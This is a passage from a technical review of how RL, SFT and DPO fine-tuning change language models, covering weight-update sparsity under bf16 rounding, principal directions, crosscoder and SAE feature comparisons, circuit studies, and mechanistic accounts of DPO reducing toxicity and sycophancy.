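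To describe these locations, the paper uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength (its *singular value*). The directions of the strongest patterns are the matrix's *principal directions*. RL barely rotated them or altered their strengths, while SFT did both much more. The paper also identifies *principal weights* by rebuilding the matrix from its strongest patterns and taking the largest entries. RL changed fewer principal weights than chance would predict, and more of the weights with small values. Zhu and colleagues conclude that RL and SFT change different regions of a model's weights, even at similar task performance. Their DPO and SimPO checkpoints showed the same kind of changes as RL.

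### The Three-Gate account

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern with three successive constraints, which they call gates. The first limits the size of a step. On-policy RL reweights answers the model already gives, so a small update changes its output distribution only slightly. If the KL divergence between the new and old distributions is at most $K$, the change in the weights, $\Delta$, approximately satisfies

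$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is a lower bound on how sensitive the outputs are to a move in any direction that the update uses.

The second gate concerns the direction of the step. A pretrained network's outputs are much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, so a step with a limited KL divergence can go further in the less sensitive directions. Measuring sensitivity directly would take too much computation, so the paper uses the principal weights as a stand-in for the sensitive directions. It also shows that if a step changes a matrix $W$ by $\Delta W$, the top $k$ directions of $W$ rotate by an angle whose sine is at most $\|\Delta W\|_2/\gamma_k$, where $\gamma_k$ is the gap between the $k$th singular value and the next.

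The third gate is rounding. Outside the regions where RL makes its larger changes, many updates are too small to alter the stored 16-bit values. On this view, the pretrained model biases RL toward changing certain regions, and the sparsity is a visible side effect of that bias.

A rotation test supports the claim that the pretrained weights determine which weights RL changes. In an attention head, the matrix $W_v$ produces a vector and $W_o$ carries it to the rest of the network. As in the earlier example with $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$, rotating the vector and undoing the rotation in $W_o$ changes the individual weights but not the layer's output. Zhu and colleagues did this in one layer of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in another layer they both rotated the vectors and reordered the heads. They then ran RL and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from a run on the unmodified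 model. The overlap fell to chance in the two altered layers but remained high in the others.

The test shows that the locations depend on the particular numbers in the matrices, not only on the function they compute. But it doesn't distinguish the second gate from the third. Rotation also changes which weights are large or small, and reordering the heads moves weights to new positions, so the overlap would fall even if rounding alone determined which changes were visible.

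The first gate has a different weakness because its bound assumes a small step, and SFT with a low enough learning rate also takes small steps. The DPO and SimPO checkpoints both showed the same pattern as RL, although neither method needs on-policy sampling and SimPO also has no reference model. Small updates may be enough to produce this pattern.

### Small steps and coarse rounding

Bf16 can represent only 128 values between one power of two and the next, so the gaps between values grow with the size of the number. The gap is about 0.008 between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 between 8 and 16. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) estimates that a weight $w$ must move by about $|w|/256$ before its stored value changes. Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that scales each step by the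 recent size of the gradient. A typical step is therefore about as large as the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or small.

A weight of 0.02 has to move by about $0.02/256 \approx 7.8\times10^{-5}$ for the change to register. At a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$, which Miahi and Belilovsky use for RL, this takes about 26 steps in the same direction. It takes about 4 steps at $2\times10^{-5}$, the highest SFT rate in the comparison above, and about 156 at the PRIME rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. These counts are approximate because a weight may start close to a rounding boundary or far from one.

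The training software determines whether smaller steps are lost. In the standard setup, the optimizer updates a 32-bit master copy of the weights, and the software rounds this copy to bf16 whenever the model computes an output. Small steps add up in the master copy until they change the rounded value. If the software stores only bf16 weights, steps below the threshold are lost. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which includes DPO and SFT runs on small Llama models, notes that training directly in bf16 needs a higher learning rate to make up for these losses.

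Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models of up to 7 billion parameters with GRPO. At each step, about 99% of the gradients were non-zero, but about 99% of the bf16 weights did not change. In these models, 95 to 98% of the weights were so large that rounding would usually erase a single typical update. This undermines Mukherjee and colleagues' interpretation that training leaves most weights untouched. Higher learning rates changed more of the weights at each step, although RL became unstable above about $5\times10^{-6}$.

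The same experiments give only weak evidence against the idea that on-policy data causes the sparsity. When the model generated new answers only once every 32 steps, more than 98.5% of the bf16 weights still stayed the same at each step. The evidence is weak because answers from a few dozen steps earlier are still close to what the model would currently write.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured both the 32-bit and bf16 copies of the weights during GRPO training of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. An average update left 0.54% of the 32-bit weights unchanged, compared with 99.39% of the bf16 weights. The figure was 97.57% in fp16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding than bf16, and 99.93% in an 8-bit format. Nearly every weight changed in the 32-bit copy, but most of the changes were too small to appear in the lower-precision formats.

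These figures describe changes from one update to the next, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues compared the model at the start of training with the model at the end. Sparsity can differ greatly between the two comparisons. If each update changed a random 0.6% of the weights, about 84% would have changed at least once after 300 updates. But the same positions tend to change repeatedly. By the tenth update in the run that Hu and colleagues tracked, 72 to 77% of the positions that changed had changed before. Many of these are probably small weights, whose stored values can change with only a small update, or weights near a rounding boundary that switch back and forth.

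The per-update figures alone therefore cannot show that rounding accounts for the difference between the first and last checkpoints. The 32-bit runs by Shenfeld and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because the sparsity disappeared in those runs without any change in performance. That result also weakens Mukherjee and colleagues' suggestion that RL preserves earlier abilities because it changes fewer weights.

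### What rounding leaves unexplained

Without coarse rounding, almost no weights would stay exactly unchanged. Zhu and colleagues accept this, and they found that raising the learning rate also removed most of the sparsity. They disagree with Miahi and Belilovsky about how much more is needed to explain the sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky argue that RL's low learning rates make most updates too small to change weights stored in bf16. Zhu and colleagues say that rounding amplifies the sparsity, and they point out that their software kept the optimizer's calculations in 32 bits, so repeated small updates in the same direction would have accumulated and eventually changed the stored weight.

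A rough calculation supports this argument. One of their setups ran for 300 steps of four updates each, at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. If all 1,200 updates moved a weight in the same direction, it would change by about $1.2\times10^{-3}$, or 15 times the threshold for a weight of 0.02. If the directions were random, it would typically change by about $3.5\times10^{-5}$, less than half the threshold. So weights of this size that end up unchanged must have received updates that largely canceled out or were unusually small. Rounding doesn't explain why that would happen more in RL than in SFT.

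Learning rate may not fully explain the difference either. The SFT run for the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$, lower than in the GRPO runs of Miahi and Belilovsky, yet it left at most 15% of the weights unchanged. Perhaps it made many more updates, or perhaps SFT pushes weights more consistently. Comparing an SFT run and an RL run with the same learning rate and number of updates would help settle this.

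Some of the other evidence for a special RL subnetwork is weaker than it looks. Suppose that half of a model's weights are small and have a 60% chance of changing in any run, while the other half are large and have a 10% chance. Each run then changes 35% of the weights, but about 53% of the weights changed in one run also change in a second, independent run. That is close to the overlap between DPO runs with different seeds, so differences in weight size alone could explain that overlap.

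Weight size could also explain part of RL's apparent avoidance of principal weights, because a large weight must change more for the change to survive rounding. When Zhu and colleagues excluded principal weights with small values, the overlap with RL's changes fell further, as it would if rounding were hiding changes to the large ones. The rotation measurements don't rely on counting changed weights, but the paper's bound implies that any sufficiently small update causes little rotation, and the 14B comparison matched mathematics performance, not update size.

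The best evidence that location matters is an experiment by Zhu and colleagues that restricted which weights RL could change. After 320 steps, a 1.5B model averaged 57.4% on four mathematics benchmarks when all weights could change, 53.8% when only the principal half could, and 55.4% when only the other half could. This suggests that the non-principal weights are somewhat more useful for RL, but the difference is modest. Without the same experiment for SFT, the result doesn't show that the two methods differ.

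### Six losses on one set of solutions

Two training runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions. Researchers can compare the directions by treating each update as one long vector and computing the cosine of the angle between two of them. A cosine of 1 means the updates point the same way, and 0 means they are orthogonal. In *Sparsity Curse* (2026), the updates of separately trained RL models were orthogonal to each other, whereas those of SFT models shared principal directions.

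In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared the weight changes produced by six losses. They started each run from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and drew the training data from one set of mathematics solutions by a larger model. They used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains two small matrices whose product is added to a larger one. They applied it only to the attention matrices, so the MLPs did not change. They later added runs with online (on-policy) RL.

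| Training | Cosine with the SFT update |
|---|---|
| RFT: SFT on correct solutions only | 0.98 |
| RIFT: SFT with solutions weighted by reward | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO: GRPO's loss on the fixed solutions | 0.74 |
| DFT: SFT with each token weighted by the model's own probability for it | 0.57 |
| DPO | 0.06 |
| Online GRPO | 0.03 |

RFT and RIFT thus moved the model in almost the same direction as SFT on all the solutions, right and wrong. Offline GRPO's update shared much of that direction but also had an orthogonal component equal to about 67% of the update's length, and a larger share in the last layers. DFT departed further from SFT than offline GRPO did, even though it is a one-line modification of SFT that uses no reward.

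Online GRPO uses much the same loss as offline GRPO, but its update was almost orthogonal to SFT's. Nikolich and colleagues attribute this to on-policy sampling. They also list a lower learning rate and fewer steps for the online run, so sampling may not be the only cause. The orthogonality also does not imply that RL methods share a distinctive direction, since the updates from two online RL methods were nearly orthogonal to each other (−0.16).

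These cosines also depend on the random seed, because LoRA starts from random matrices. Two SFT runs with different seeds had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.36, depending on the learning rate, so the very high agreement among the SFT variants comes partly from their shared seed. The main output direction of each matrix's update is a more stable measure. It agreed at 0.99 between SFT runs with different seeds but only at 0.11 between SFT and DPO, so the random starting matrices are unlikely to explain DPO's different direction.

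The difference between DPO and SFT could still come from the training settings. DPO used a learning rate one-tenth of SFT's, and in the SFT runs a tenfold change in the rate lowered the cosine to about 0.55. The data also differed more than their shared source suggests, since DPO trained on about 1,800 pairs and the other methods on about 75,000 solutions. At the reported checkpoint, after 1,000 steps with batches of 32, DPO would have gone through its pairs about 18 times, while SFT would have seen less than half of its data.

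A small or sparse update seems to be a feature of particular DPO recipes rather than of the loss itself, although DPO is commonly thought to barely change a model. In this study, DPO's update was about 13 times smaller than SFT's. But a tenfold increase in the learning rate made SFT updates about three times as large, so DPO's lower learning rate probably accounts for a good part of the difference. The DPO update was also spread over more directions, with an effective rank of 24.5 compared with about 16 for SFT. The study cannot show how many weights DPO leaves unchanged, because a LoRA update generally alters every entry of the matrices it applies to. In other studies that trained all the weights, the unchanged share after DPO ranged from about 7% to 95%.

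Nikolich and colleagues also compared activations using CKA, a similarity score that reaches 1 when two models arrange the same inputs in the same way. In the late layers, the DPO model's similarity to the offline GRPO and DFT models was only about 0.45. This could mean that a small weight change had a large internal effect, or that the other models had moved away from the starting model while DPO stayed close to it. The second explanation fits the accuracy figures better. On grade-school math problems, the starting model scored 94.0% and the DPO model 94.2%, while SFT and offline GRPO fell to about 87%.

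The paper also reports a barrier between the RIFT and DPO models, meaning that mixtures of their weights perform badly. However, the reported losses increase steadily from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64 at the DPO end, with no peak between the two models. The test also scores a bare answer placed right after the question, which penalizes DPO for writing longer solutions. A fairer comparison of SFT and DPO would use the same learning rate for both, which would mean lowering the rate for SFT because DPO diverged at higher rates in this setup.

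## Features and circuits after training on new tasks

Comparing a model's weights before and after training shows how much they changed, but not what the changes do. To find out, researchers have compared SFT-trained and RL-trained models on mathematics and science questions. Most report that SFT builds more new structure, while RL mainly reuses what the starting model already has. But the SFT models were usually trained on another model's answers, so the loss is only one possible cause of the difference.

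### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

The individual numbers in a model's activations rarely mean anything on their own. As *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) explains, models compress many *features*, or recognizable properties of the text, into a smaller number of dimensions. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to separate these features again. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

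$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In this version, TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 12,288 features for a model with 1,536-dimensional activations, and at most 32 features could be active at once. Researchers label a feature by looking at the text that activates it most.

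Separately trained SAEs are hard to compare. They number their features arbitrarily, and the data release *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* points out that retraining an SAE shifts its features even when the language model stays the same. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one set of features for two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text, computes a single list of feature strengths, and rebuilds each model's activations with a separate decoder. Feature $k$ therefore has two decoder vectors, $d_k^{\text{base}}$ and $d_k^{\text{tuned}}$, and their sizes give a score for how specific it is to the tuned model:

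$$r_k = \frac{\|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}{\|d_k^{\text{base}}\|_1 + \|d_k^{\text{tuned}}\|_1}$$

A score of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally, 1 means only the tuned model uses it, and 0 means only the base model does. The score is informative because crosscoder training penalizes large decoder vectors, so a vector shrinks if it does little to rebuild its model's activations. The same penalty can make a feature look absent from a model that uses it weakly.

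### More model-specific features after SFT

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen base models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy of each model with GRPO and another with SFT, then trained crosscoders on activations from the middle layer.

Most features scored close to 0.5 after either method, as expected, since several hundred updates on mathematics leave most of a model's knowledge of language in place. After SFT, many features scored above 0.8, some of them close to 1, while others fell close to 0, as if training had removed them. After RL, few features scored near either extreme. A crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and RL models together showed the same pattern, as did a repeat with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

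Unequal learning of the task cannot easily explain this result. The RL models did better on the MATH-500 benchmark, scoring 77.0% to SFT's 68.4% for the smaller model but only 71.4% to 69.2% for the larger one. The paper says that its setup allows it to attribute any difference solely to the training method. That claim is too strong because, although both methods used the same problems, SFT used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-5}$, 50 times RL's, and its answers came from a 32-billion-parameter model. The crosscoders' training text may also have favored SFT-specific features, since half of it consisted of reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and the SFT models had just learned to write similar long traces.

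Shi and colleagues also report that SFT's distinctive features appear early and persist, while RL's keep changing. This evidence is weaker because they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint and compared the 50 most distinctive features. They warn in the same paper that a feature number does not refer to the same feature across separately trained crosscoders.

### Whether the new features cause anything

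A feature may be specific to one model without affecting its answers. To test this for RL, Shi and colleagues collected questions that the RL model answered correctly and the base model got wrong. They looked for features more active in the RL model on such questions across five multiple-choice tests, and found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail 14 to 46% of the questions, depending on the model and the test. Forcing them to a high value in the base models corrected 12.5 to 56% of their answers. The effects also appeared on two tests that were not used to choose the features.

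These numbers are hard to interpret because the RL model starts at 100% on the selected questions and the base model at 0%, so any disturbance can only lower the first score and raise the second. A base model that began guessing at random would get 25% of the four-choice questions right. The paper reports no comparison with randomly chosen features, which would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone. All seven tests were multiple-choice, so the features might help a model answer in that format and have little to do with general reasoning. The smaller base model scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about chance for five options, which suggests it had trouble with the format. The study has no equivalent test of the SFT-specific features.

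In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained on mathematics by GRPO. The features specific to the GRPO model reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder with other seeds. But removing these features had no detectably greater effect on the task than removing random features of similar magnitude as a control. The test used 100 paired examples and could have missed a small effect.

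They also fed crosscoders activations from the base model on both sides. When the activations were identical, none of 12 crosscoders found a model-specific feature. When they came from different halves of the data, the crosscoders found 50 to 200 times as many such features as in the comparison with the GRPO model, even though both sides used the same model. Shi and colleagues used the same text for every model, so they avoided this particular error. Still, a large number of model-specific features shows that two sets of activations differ systematically, but not necessarily that one model has gained many new mechanisms.

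RL-specific features do seem to matter in at least one case. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues studied a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to call software tools through RL. Across 48 crosscoders, replacing the RL model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised its tool-call accuracy by an average of 31 percentage points, compared with about 7 points for the base model. A perfect reconstruction would have changed nothing, so the crosscoders must have altered the activations in a way that helped. The researchers attribute the effect to a small set of RL-specific features. Tool calls have a rigid format, which may make them easier to trace to a few features than mathematical reasoning.

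### Circuits that keep or lose their attention heads

*Circuit discovery* starts from a model's components, such as attention heads, instead of features. In the basic method, a researcher runs the model on a question and on an altered version of it, such as one with a different molecule. The researcher then copies one head's output from the second run into the first and checks whether the answer changes. Testing every combination of heads would take too long, so researchers use approximations.

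Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, learned a number $m_h$ between 0 and 1 for each head $h$. The head's output became a mixture of its outputs in the two runs:

$$\tilde{a}_h = (1-m_h)\,a_h^{\text{original}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{altered}}$$

Training adjusted these numbers to make the altered question's answer likely while keeping their sum small, and gradually pushed each number toward 0 or 1. The heads whose numbers ended near 1 formed the circuit. The researchers searched for a circuit separately in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a copy trained on science questions with SFT, and a copy trained with a variant of GRPO.

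| Model | Heads in the circuit | Share of the base circuit kept | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 297 of 576 | 100% | – |
| SFT | about 265 | 52% | 46% |
| RL | about 296 | 68% | 51% |

The last column gives the overlap expected if the search had picked the same number of heads at random. The SFT circuit overlaps with the base circuit only slightly more than that. Either SFT replaced most of the circuit, or the search is unstable and returns different heads each time. A second search on the unchanged base model would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report one. Each circuit reproduced its model's performance on the task, but several different circuits in one model could do that.

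SFT and RL kept similar shares of the base circuit in models that had learned little of the task, scoring below 50% on the science questions. In models that scored above 65%, RL kept 15.8 percentage points more. In runs tracked over time, SFT's share fell from 63.5% after one pass through the data to 59.0% after two, while RL's rose from 69.8% to 72.5%. RL kept more of the circuit even though its outputs had moved further from the base model's in KL divergence.

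Grouping models by accuracy is a useful step toward comparing models with matched behavior, but the top group has no upper limit. The paper also reports smaller gains on the task from RL, so the SFT models in that group may have learned more than the RL models. It doesn't give the learning rates or the number of runs or seeds. The RL model's starting point is also unclear. According to the methods section, RL continued from the SFT model, in which case RL must have restored heads that SFT had removed from the circuit. But the graph of the tracked runs shows both methods starting from the full base circuit.

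In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found a similar contrast by another method. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on one dataset, using SFT on written reasoning traces in one run and GRPO in another. Every 100 steps, they used gradients to estimate how much each connection between the model's components contributed to its output. SFT added many attention heads to the circuit, about half of them within 100 steps, and most stayed. GRPO added only a few at a time, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

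The SFT model also got worse at mathematics overall, making more new errors than it corrected. The comparison is therefore between a model that SFT made worse and one that GRPO improved at some checkpoints. The prompts may also have influenced the circuits. Park and colleagues found each circuit by contrasting typical openings from ordinary models with those from reasoning models, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". Some of the new heads may support that style of writing, which SFT on reasoning traces teaches directly.

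The contrast was weaker in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where GRPO eventually activated many heads across the early and middle layers, much as SFT did. Park and colleagues suggest that Llama started out weaker at mathematics and had more to learn. If so, GRPO may have added few heads in Qwen partly because Qwen already knew more.

### Preference optimization in the circuit studies

Only one of these studies includes DPO. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) examined four pairs of publicly released models with about 7 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of an SFT model and the same model after further training with PPO, GRPO or DPO. They used gradients to estimate how much the loss would change without each connection between attention blocks and MLPs. They kept only mathematics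 questions that both models answered correctly with solutions of similar length.

The average score mostly rose after online RL, by 13 to 20% for the PPO model on the longest stretches of text analyzed. It fell by 1 to 5% for the DPO model. After PPO and GRPO, the scores were also generally more varied and less dominated by a few strong connections. DPO reduced that dominance too but had no consistent effect on variety.

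Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy sampling. That is possible, but the study's only DPO model came from a different SFT model than the PPO and GRPO models did. The study also had no control in which SFT continued for longer. The results therefore give a reason to doubt that DPO has the same internal effects as online RL, even though the weight changes from the two often look similar. They provide little evidence about how DPO differs from SFT.

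Higher scores are also not enough to identify the components behind an improvement. *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both how strongly components responded and how much the probability of correct answers depended on them. The pattern of responses was almost the same for every type of task, at 99.6 on a scale where 100 means identical proportions. The pattern of dependence varied more between tasks, at 82.8 after GRPO.

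### RL's effect on late layers and formatting

Du and colleagues followed RL in more detail but did not train an SFT model for comparison. They ran GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and saved 13 checkpoints over 600 steps. They trained a single SAE on activations from all the checkpoints, so each feature had the same direction at every checkpoint.

The largest change in any feature's average activation was 0.013 in layer 6 and 0.060 in layer 27, near the output. About ten features accounted for most of the change. Those that strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a reasoning step and the markers around formulas, while those that weakened responded more to the people, objects and units in a problem. Much of this is explained by the rewards, which counted an answer as correct only if it appeared inside a tag or a box. Du and colleagues also measured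 the changes at the last token of the prompt, where a change in answer format is likely to show.

They then added the strengthened features' directions to the base model's activations without any further training.

| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
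| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The added features reproduced RL's effect on formatting, but neither intervention clearly improved the underlying mathematics. Longer training did, with accuracy on answers in any format rising from 30.0% to 40.8% after another 2,000 steps. Another group of features seemed to support the arithmetic. Removing them from an RL model cut its accuracy on grade-school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, but strengthening them in the base model recovered only a small part of RL's gain. So even in this model, RL improves reasoning by more than strengthening a few fixed directions.

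Du and colleagues also wanted to test whether RL can create features that the starting model lacks. They describe a synthetic benchmark with known features but report no results from it. They found that a related base model could solve all 29 problems that the model solved only after RL, when given 64 attempts at each. This suggests that RL made existing solutions more likely, but the model could still have learned new features for finding them more reliably.

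Without an SFT model for comparison, the study cannot show that late-layer or formatting changes are specific to RL, and other evidence suggests that they aren't. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) trained models for several generations on their own outputs and also found that representations changed more in deeper layers. Du and colleagues found that adding worked examples to the prompt, without any training, shifted features in a way that correlated with RL's changes (0.46). SFT on answers in the required format might well strengthen the same features.

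Combining a study of RL with a separate study of SFT does not fill the gap either. In *SAEPO* (2026), RL models kept 94 to 97% of the base model's 1,000 most frequently active features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that features diverged significantly after SFT, although the raw activations remained very similar. The two studies use different measures, so their results cannot be compared directly, even though they seem to fit the usual contrast. A model can keep nearly all of its most common features while their strengths change considerably.

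### The comparison at equal task gain

The larger Qwen model in Shi and colleagues' study provides the best evidence that SFT changes a model's internals more than RL does, even when both methods teach the task equally well. Its SFT and RL versions scored about two points apart on MATH-500, yet SFT produced many more model-specific features. The highest-accuracy group in Rojas Nunez and colleagues' study also supports this, though its SFT and RL models were less closely matched in accuracy. Together, these results make it fairly likely that common SFT recipes reorganize a small model more than common RL recipes do at a similar task score.

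The feature and circuit studies discussed here do not show that the SFT loss is responsible for the gap between SFT and RL. A more informative experiment would add an SFT run on the RL model's own correct answers, with a learning rate chosen to match the RL model's score, but none of the studies includes one. Earlier results give some reason to expect a smaller gap in that run. SFT on such answers left most weights unchanged in Mukherjee and colleagues' comparison, and a lower learning rate greatly reduced forgetting in Joshi and colleagues' experiments.

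Du and colleagues could have missed a new feature, because their SAE left about 52% of the variation in activations unexplained. Even an SAE that explains most of the variation can fail to recover the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. One common type explained 80 to 89% of the variation, but its features had an average similarity of only 0.32 to 0.49 to the true ones. The TopK type, which Du and colleagues used, averaged 0.64 to 0.83.

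All the language models in these comparisons had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and most of the tasks had answers that a program could check. Llama's broader changes under GRPO suggest that the difference between the methods may depend on how much a model has already learned about the task. A larger model might need little new structure under either method, or it might have more capacity to form it. There is even less evidence for preference optimization, because no study here compared the features or circuits of DPO and SFT models trained from the same checkpoint.

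## Internal changes behind sycophancy, toxicity and refusal

Some studies of unwanted behaviors compare preference-trained and SFT models that share a starting checkpoint, a comparison that is missing for new tasks. They suggest that DPO can change a model's outputs while leaving most of its internal mechanisms in place. It is much less clear whether SFT would do the same if it used similar answers and changed the behavior by the same amount.

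### How DPO made GPT-2 less toxic

An early account comes from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, who used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small 24-layer model, produce less toxic text. Their explanation depends on how an MLP works. Each unit $i$ has a *key vector* $k_i$, which determines the inputs that activate it, and a *value vector* $v_i$, which it contributes to the output when active:

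$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i g(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $g$ is the activation function, and $x$ is the *residual stream*, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to.

To find units that promote toxic text, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's activations for about 560,000 comments labeled toxic or non-toxic. They then selected the 128 value vectors whose directions were closest to the classifier's. The ones they list promote swear words, insults and sexual terms. Subtracting one of them from the last layer lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

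GPT-2 generated both answers in each DPO pair by continuing a sentence from Wikipedia. The preferred answer was its own most likely continuation, and the rejected one was a continuation steered toward toxicity. After training on about 6,000 pairs, the model had a toxicity score of 0.208 and was only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Training barely changed the toxic units. Every set of weights in the trained model, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. But the toxic units were less active. Lee and colleagues traced this to tiny changes in many earlier MLP units, which together shifted the residual stream away from the region that activates the toxic units.

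Most of those earlier units were inactive on the provocative prompts, but changing them still had an effect because GPT-2's activation function gives an inactive unit a small negative value instead of zero. A change to the unit's value vector therefore pushes the residual stream slightly in the opposite direction. In the layers just before one of the most toxic units, most value vectors had indeed moved opposite to the overall shift.

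The researchers then made seven toxic units in the DPO model easier to activate by multiplying their key vectors by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model's general text prediction was unaffected. This shows that the DPO model had kept units that could produce toxic text. It is weaker evidence that DPO works mainly by avoiding those units, because making them ten times as sensitive might raise toxicity in any version of GPT-2.

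The study had no SFT model, so it can't show that this kind of bypass is specific to DPO. Lee and colleagues suggest that the changes were small and widely spread because alignment losses discourage departures from the original model. Another possible reason is that the preferred answers were already the model's most likely ones. SFT on the same text might also have changed the weights very little.

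### The chart of a behavior

*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang et al., 2026) directly compares DPO and SFT on two failures, repetition (getting stuck in a loop) and *sycophancy* (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). It describes each behavior by a *chart*, a small set of directions along which certain MLP units vary.

To build a chart, they record the activity of a model's MLP units on text that shows the behavior and text that doesn't. They train a classifier to tell the two apart using as few units as possible, and keep the units whose activity counts as evidence for the behavior. In Llama-3.1-8B, this left 26 units for repetition and 92 for sycophancy. They then use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the activity of these units varies most. The chart consists of enough of these directions to account for 90% of the variation.

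If the columns of a matrix $U$ hold these directions and $\phi(x)$ is the activity of the selected units on input $x$, the probability of the behavior is roughly

$$p(\text{behavior}\mid x) \approx \sigma\big(\beta^\top U^\top \phi(x) + \tau\big)$$

The product $U^\top\phi(x)$ gives the model's position in the chart. The vector $\beta$ sets how strongly that position affects the behavior, and $\tau$ sets the threshold.

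Training can move the chart itself by changing $U$, so that different combinations of units carry the behavior. It can also change the chart's *occupancy*, meaning the positions the model typically takes up in it, or the *readout*, $\beta$ and $\tau$, so that the same position has a different effect on the output. Wang and colleagues call the first change *rewriting* and the other two *reweighting*.

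Suppose that a chart has one direction, with $\beta = 2$ and $\tau = -1$, and that a flattering prompt puts the model at position 1. The probability of a sycophantic answer is then $\sigma(1)$, or 73%. Training can lower it to $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%, either by shifting the position to 0 with $\tau$ fixed or by lowering $\tau$ to −3 with the position fixed. We therefore can't tell from the rate of sycophantic answers alone whether training changed the position or $\tau$.

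To check that the charts affect behavior, the researchers amplified or suppressed the repetition chart's contribution in 23 models. Every model repeated itself more with amplification than with suppression, by 12 percentage points on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, which they used to compare training methods, the difference was only about 3 points. That model already repeated itself about 90% of the time.

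### How far SFT and DPO moved the charts

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to show more of each behavior and, separately, to show less of it. They did this with SFT, with DPO from the base model, and with DPO from the SFT model. They then measured the overlap between each new chart and the base model's chart:

$$S = \frac{1}{k}\,\|U_{\text{base}}^\top U_{\text{new}}\|_F^2$$

This is the average squared cosine of the angles between two charts with $k$ directions each. It equals 1 if the charts span the same space and 0 if they are orthogonal.

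| Behavior and aim | Overlap after SFT | Overlap after DPO | Overlap after SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More repetition | 0.693 | 0.960 | 0.598 |
| Less repetition | 0.711 | 0.920 | 0.604 |
| More sycophancy | 0.773 | 0.938 | 0.721 |
| Less sycophancy | 0.804 | 0.939 | 0.695 |
| Mean | 0.745 | 0.939 | 0.654 |
| Mean angle | 25.1° | 7.6° | 32.8° |

The charts moved much further after SFT than after DPO in all four cases. Applying DPO after SFT further reduced their overlap with the base model. A typical DPO model starts from an SFT checkpoint, so it would also carry SFT's changes.

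The paper calls its DPO runs "reward optimization", and some of its figures label them RL. None of these runs used online RL, so the results are not evidence about PPO or GRPO.

The researchers also passed the same truthful and sycophantic answers through each model and plotted the activations in the base model's sycophancy chart. After DPO, the paths stayed mostly within the region the base model used. After SFT, the paths for both truthful and sycophantic answers moved elsewhere, so some of the movement may be a general change in how the SFT model processes answers, not specific to sycophancy.

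### Unequal changes in behavior

DPO hardly changed the behaviors, which is the biggest problem with the comparison. On a score for preferring sycophantic answers, the SFT model trained toward sycophancy reached 0.65 and the one trained away from it reached 0.33, while the two DPO models scored 0.47 and 0.44. On a measure of repeated text, the SFT models scored 0.72 and 0.37. The DPO results were the reverse of what training intended, with 0.40 for the model trained to repeat more and 0.43 for the one trained to repeat less.

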